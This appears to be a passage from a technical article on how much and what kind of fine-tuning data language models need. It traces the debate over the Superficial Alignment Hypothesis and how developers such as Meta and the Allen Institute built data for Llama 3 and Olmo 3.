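Mathematics and instruction-following scores improved by 7 to 9 points, with gains continuing well past the 27,540 examples at which Meta stopped. Knowledge scores didn't change, as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis would predict. Training runs were also longer on the larger sets, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the extra examples.

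### Reasoning models

In 2025, two projects, LIMO and s1, applied LIMA's approach to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Each used about 1,000 carefully chosen hard problems. Defenders of the hypothesis cite both as evidence that even difficult reasoning needs little fine-tuning data.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, each with 31,600 examples, to find the best way to build a reasoning dataset, then scaled up to 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the full set scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, up from 8 percent. The same starting model did less well when trained on LIMO or on s1.1, a version of the s1 set. It seems that small sets can get a model to reason at length but leave it well short of what it could achieve, at least at this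 model size.

The experiments gave mixed results on quality. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing wrong or weak answers, and none helped significantly. Collecting at least 16 answers to each question did help, although it added no new questions. Taking questions from one or two excellent sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16, contrary to the usual advice about diversity. The choice of model to write the answers also mattered. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, producing better training data than DeepSeek-R1 even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the same benchmarks.

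### Why the results differ, and the defenders' reply

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small model would have chosen the same next token as a larger reasoning model. Between an ordinary chat model and its base model, mismatches become rarer as the answer goes on. Between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one, they fall to about 20 percent of tokens and then rise to about 30 percent. A small reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout, so model size isn't the cause. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following, but many of the mismatches were over words like "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of a sentence, which look a lot like style.

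The number of examples needed also depends on the base model. Zhou and colleagues found 1,000 examples enough at 65 billion parameters but preferred at least 2,000 at 7 billion for stability, and Jha and colleagues saw a similar difference. Larger models may need fewer examples to become usable, but in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the larger models' scores also rose faster as the data grew.

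Changing how models are graded can reverse the ranking of two data selection methods. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, one method scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a model judges chat answers, ahead of RDS+ at 45.6. On a reading comprehension test, the same method scored 17.0 and RDS+ scored 89.0.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that critics have tested a claim it need not make. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it in terms of information. Let θ be a pretrained model, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

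$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of parameter changes. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

On GSM8K, the pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. They accept that reaching the highest possible score may take far more information, which is why they included the target δ in the definition. On this reading, Raghavendra and colleagues' power law doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it concerns how far performance can rise rather than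 how little information a model needs to become good.

That is a fair defence of the idea that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, but it gives less support to the idea that developers can stop at a few thousand examples. A developer competing for the best model cares about the last ten points as well as the first fifty. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measure only the length of the finished program, not the data used to find it, so a small file of parameter changes counts as a short program even if a developer needed a very large training set to produce it.

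## What developers did afterwards

The controlled experiments mostly used small models and ready-made data. Companies that release models have larger budgets and more goals, and several have published how they made their training examples. These reports show what a developer chose, but not how the same model would have performed with other data. A developer may use model-written answers because they are cheap, or because other developers do, and still release a good model.

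Thomas Scialom, who led Meta's work on Llama 2, also led post-training (everything after pretraining) for Llama 3, and has talked publicly about both.

### How Meta lost faith in written answers

In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Scialom gave the same reasons as Meta's report for preferring to have people judge answers rather than write them. He added that he had at first seen comparisons as the affordable substitute for writing, and that with an infinite budget he might have had people write everything.

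He gave more detail on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in July 2024. He had millions of dollars for annotation and planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations, plus some comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. After a few weeks, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were better than the annotators' most of the time. He suspected that the annotators were bad, looked at the answers, and concluded that the model was simply good.

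Scialom's account goes further than Meta's published one, in which Meta checked 180 examples and described the model's answers as "often competitive". The published wording is probably safer, since Scialom was speaking a year later and remembered about 10,000 demonstrations instead of 27,540. But if he has the order of events right, Meta stopped collecting demonstrations because annotators no longer wrote better answers than the model, not because a test had shown that it had enough examples.

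Llama 2 also had a narrow target. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta had collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English. He had said in 2023 that users' two main complaints were excessive caution and poor coding. Meta's experience therefore supports the quantity claim at most for helpful conversation in English.

### Llama 3's model-written examples

Llama 3 had a new base model, which needed demonstrations before RLHF could begin. Meta could have paid people to write them again, but Scialom expected the results to be worse than what Llama 2 could produce. So Llama 2 wrote the first answers. In his words, Llama 3's post-training "doesn't have any like human written answers there basically, almost". (The podcast's written summary drops the "almost".)

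*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists three main sources for the supervised data:

- prompts from human annotators, with answers chosen by rejection sampling
- synthetic data aimed at particular skills
- small amounts of human-curated data

For rejection sampling, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt with its latest model. It ran the cycle of data collection and training six times, so each round's model helped generate the next round's examples.

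For Llama 3, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, about 100 times the number of Llama 2's demonstrations. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 models took 8,500 to 9,000 parameter updates, compared with at most 861 for Llama 2-Chat.

The model card for the first Llama 3 models mentions over 10 million human-annotated examples. Most of these are probably preference comparisons rather than examples Meta paid people to write, because Llama 2's card used similar wording for over a million examples, and nearly all of Meta's human annotations for that model were comparisons.

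Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly at coding when they trained on answers from a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and training it on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta got around this by having the model write tests along with each solution, then running the code. When something failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Only solutions that passed every check went into the training set. About 20 percent of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. So the authorship claim holds only if model-written answers come from a better model or pass through some selection or check that adds information.

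Because most of the data came from models, Meta put a lot of work into cleaning it. It used simple rules to deal with excess emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. To select high-quality examples, it kept those that scored in the top quarter on the reward model or received full marks from Llama 3 itself. The two ratings often disagreed. Meta also grouped similar conversations and removed near-duplicates, favouring examples that scored well on both quality and difficulty. Llama 2's human reviewers had judged examples one at a time, so their criteria had not covered duplication.

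Stricter filtering lowered benchmark scores when Meta kept only coding answers with perfect marks for correctness and style. The scores fell mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard problems. Meta fixed this by revising the answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed.

Meta even returned to converted academic datasets, a kind of data it had complained about in 2023. Data from other language-processing tasks, often rewritten as dialogue, made up 44.2 percent of Llama 3's multilingual fine-tuning data, while human annotations made up only 2.4 percent. The converted data was evidently useful once filtered and reformatted for a purpose.

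### Longer answers as well as more of them

Other developers' datasets grew too. The table combines the example counts given earlier with token counts from Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, and adds a research mixture from *TrajLong* (2026). The Llama 2 row uses the same assumed lengths as the estimates of that model's training run.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
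| Llama 2 demonstrations (2023) | 27,540 | 8 to 22 million | 300 to 800 |
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | about 10 million | about 190 |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | 940,000 | about 500 million | about 530 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | about 8,300 |
| TrajLong mixture (2026) | 1.2 million | 5.7 billion | about 4,800 |

Between Alpaca and Tulu 3, fine-tuning datasets grew mostly by adding examples. OpenThoughts 3 then had only about a quarter more examples than Tulu 3 but twenty times as many tokens, because a reasoning model's answer includes pages of working.

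Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, need long examples too. One example may record a whole session of reading files, running commands and fixing errors. Most of the *TrajLong* mixture is public agent data from Nvidia. Its 5,115 software-engineering records average about 60,000 tokens each, so they make up 0.4 percent of the records but about 10 percent of the training tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia model that also handles images, video and sound, describes a fine-tuning stage with 623,000 examples and 34 billion tokens, mostly long visual material. The number of examples alone is therefore a poor way to compare such sets with Meta's 27,540.

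Two changes made this growth possible and worthwhile. The first was a fall in the price of good answers, which Lambert dates to models of GPT-4's class. He says that models became far better than people at writing answers within a year or two. He counts Llama 2 among the models that weren't yet reliable enough to write them, although Meta used it to start Llama 3. Perhaps its answers were good enough for a first round that later rounds would replace.

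The second change was that developers now wanted models to do mathematics, write code, use tools and reason at length, as well as chat in a suitable manner. Each of these abilities needs its own data, and the clearest evidence of this comes from an open project at the Allen Institute for AI.

### Olmo 3

The institute publishes its training data as well as its models, so outsiders can compare the data across generations. OLMo 2 used 939,000 supervised examples, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the breakdown, which includes 227,579 examples of tool use.

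The reasoning version has a similar number of examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 2,268,468 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2,253,916 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning and the answers.

The total overstates how many different prompts the model was trained on. About 1.4 million of the 7-billion-parameter model's examples come from sets that repeat the same prompt up to 16 times with different answers. If every prompt in those sets appeared 16 times, the whole collection would have about 950,000 different prompts.

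To choose the mixture, the Olmo team started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other category at a time. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark for that skill, from 35.7 to 70.4. It left mathematics performance unchanged and lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Almost every dataset helped on at least one test, so the final mixture included some of each. Each run changed both the number and the mix of examples, but the runs show how a training set grows when a developer wants many skills and training for one can weaken another.

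The team's filters removed incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition, unclear licences and material that overlapped with the benchmarks. The filters also ran code against tests and checked answers against the constraints in the prompt. Answers written by another company's model, unlike those written by people, may name that company as the developer, so the team filtered these out. Downsampling irrelevant topics, such as requests to generate images and endless greetings, improved the model's behaviour in the team's informal tests.

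All this supports the quality claim, in the sense that developers with millions of examples still discard many of them. In Interconnects' *frontier model post training*, written after the Llama 3.1 release, Lambert called data filtering the most important part of training. But developers now define quality less by good prose and company policy and more by correctness that a program can check.

### A million prompts, with exceptions

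In the RLHF Book, Lambert now advises that around a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for excellent results in RLHF and other later training. More can still help, but the returns diminish quickly. The figure matches practice at his own institute, including Olmo 3 if one counts distinct prompts, so Olmo 3 isn't independent confirmation. He also says that later stages can correct some of the noise in the demonstrations, which makes their quality less decisive than Meta's slogan suggests.

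A million examples is about 36 times what Meta used, which counts against the claim that a small set is enough for general-purpose models. The advice makes an exception for narrow goals such as chat style, where small, focused sets can work well. In a recent example from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash on examples that the model had largely written itself. The team compared sets of 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples and chose the set of 10,000 for further cleaning.

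Bigger models may also need less supervised data. In *Post-Training Recipe Evolution and Advice*, Lambert says they mostly do, citing the 405-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and adds that much of the data doesn't help them. He warns that midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses specially chosen data, has muddled the comparison. Olmo 3's midtraining data already included instructions and worked reasoning, and a test mixture with them averaged 50.7 on the base model's benchmarks, against 48.8 without. The midtraining data also included Flan, the collection Meta started with and then set aside. A count of fine-tuning examples therefore leaves out demonstrations the model saw during midtraining.

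### When imitation stops helping

The Olmo team ran into a limit on imitation much like the one Meta had described. After the supervised stage, training Olmo 3 to imitate more answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, made it worse. The team then paired each Qwen3 32B answer with one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's answer, so no person had to compare them. These comparisons worked better than further demonstrations, as Meta had argued they would. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, and reinforcement learning eventually took it to 78.1.

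Some newer recipes blur the difference between demonstrating and judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, and combining them through on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model rates each token of it. In one common version, which Lambert sets out, the rating for token y_t is

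$$\text{rating}_t = \log \frac{q(y_t)}{p_\theta(y_t)}$$

where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p_θ the student's, both given the prompt and the answer so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the rating is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives 0.1 and the student 0.4, the rating is −1.39. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which a fixed set of demonstrations can't provide.

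### What people still write and judge

Lambert says synthetic data has "largely won" for ordinary demonstrations, except on the hardest reasoning problems, where people can still write better answers than models. This shift is the strongest evidence in the record for the authorship claim, but it is not a matched test of human and model answers to the same prompts. The lower price of synthetic data alone would have encouraged developers to switch.

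He finds more mixed evidence for preference comparisons. Academic studies get similar results from model and human judges, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Scialom told Latent Space that the benefit of collecting more human preference data hadn't levelled off. People also still create the benchmarks and correct answers that developers use to measure progress.

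Meta's annotators did some writing for Llama 3 as well. After choosing the better of two answers, they could improve it by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Scialom thought this mattered most for code, where both answers may be so bad that choosing between them teaches the model little. Linguists and native speakers wrote the small part of the multilingual data that came from people.

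People still write many of the prompts. Olmo 3's reasoning dataset includes about 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and another 6,800 that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. The Olmo team kept these prompts and had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers.
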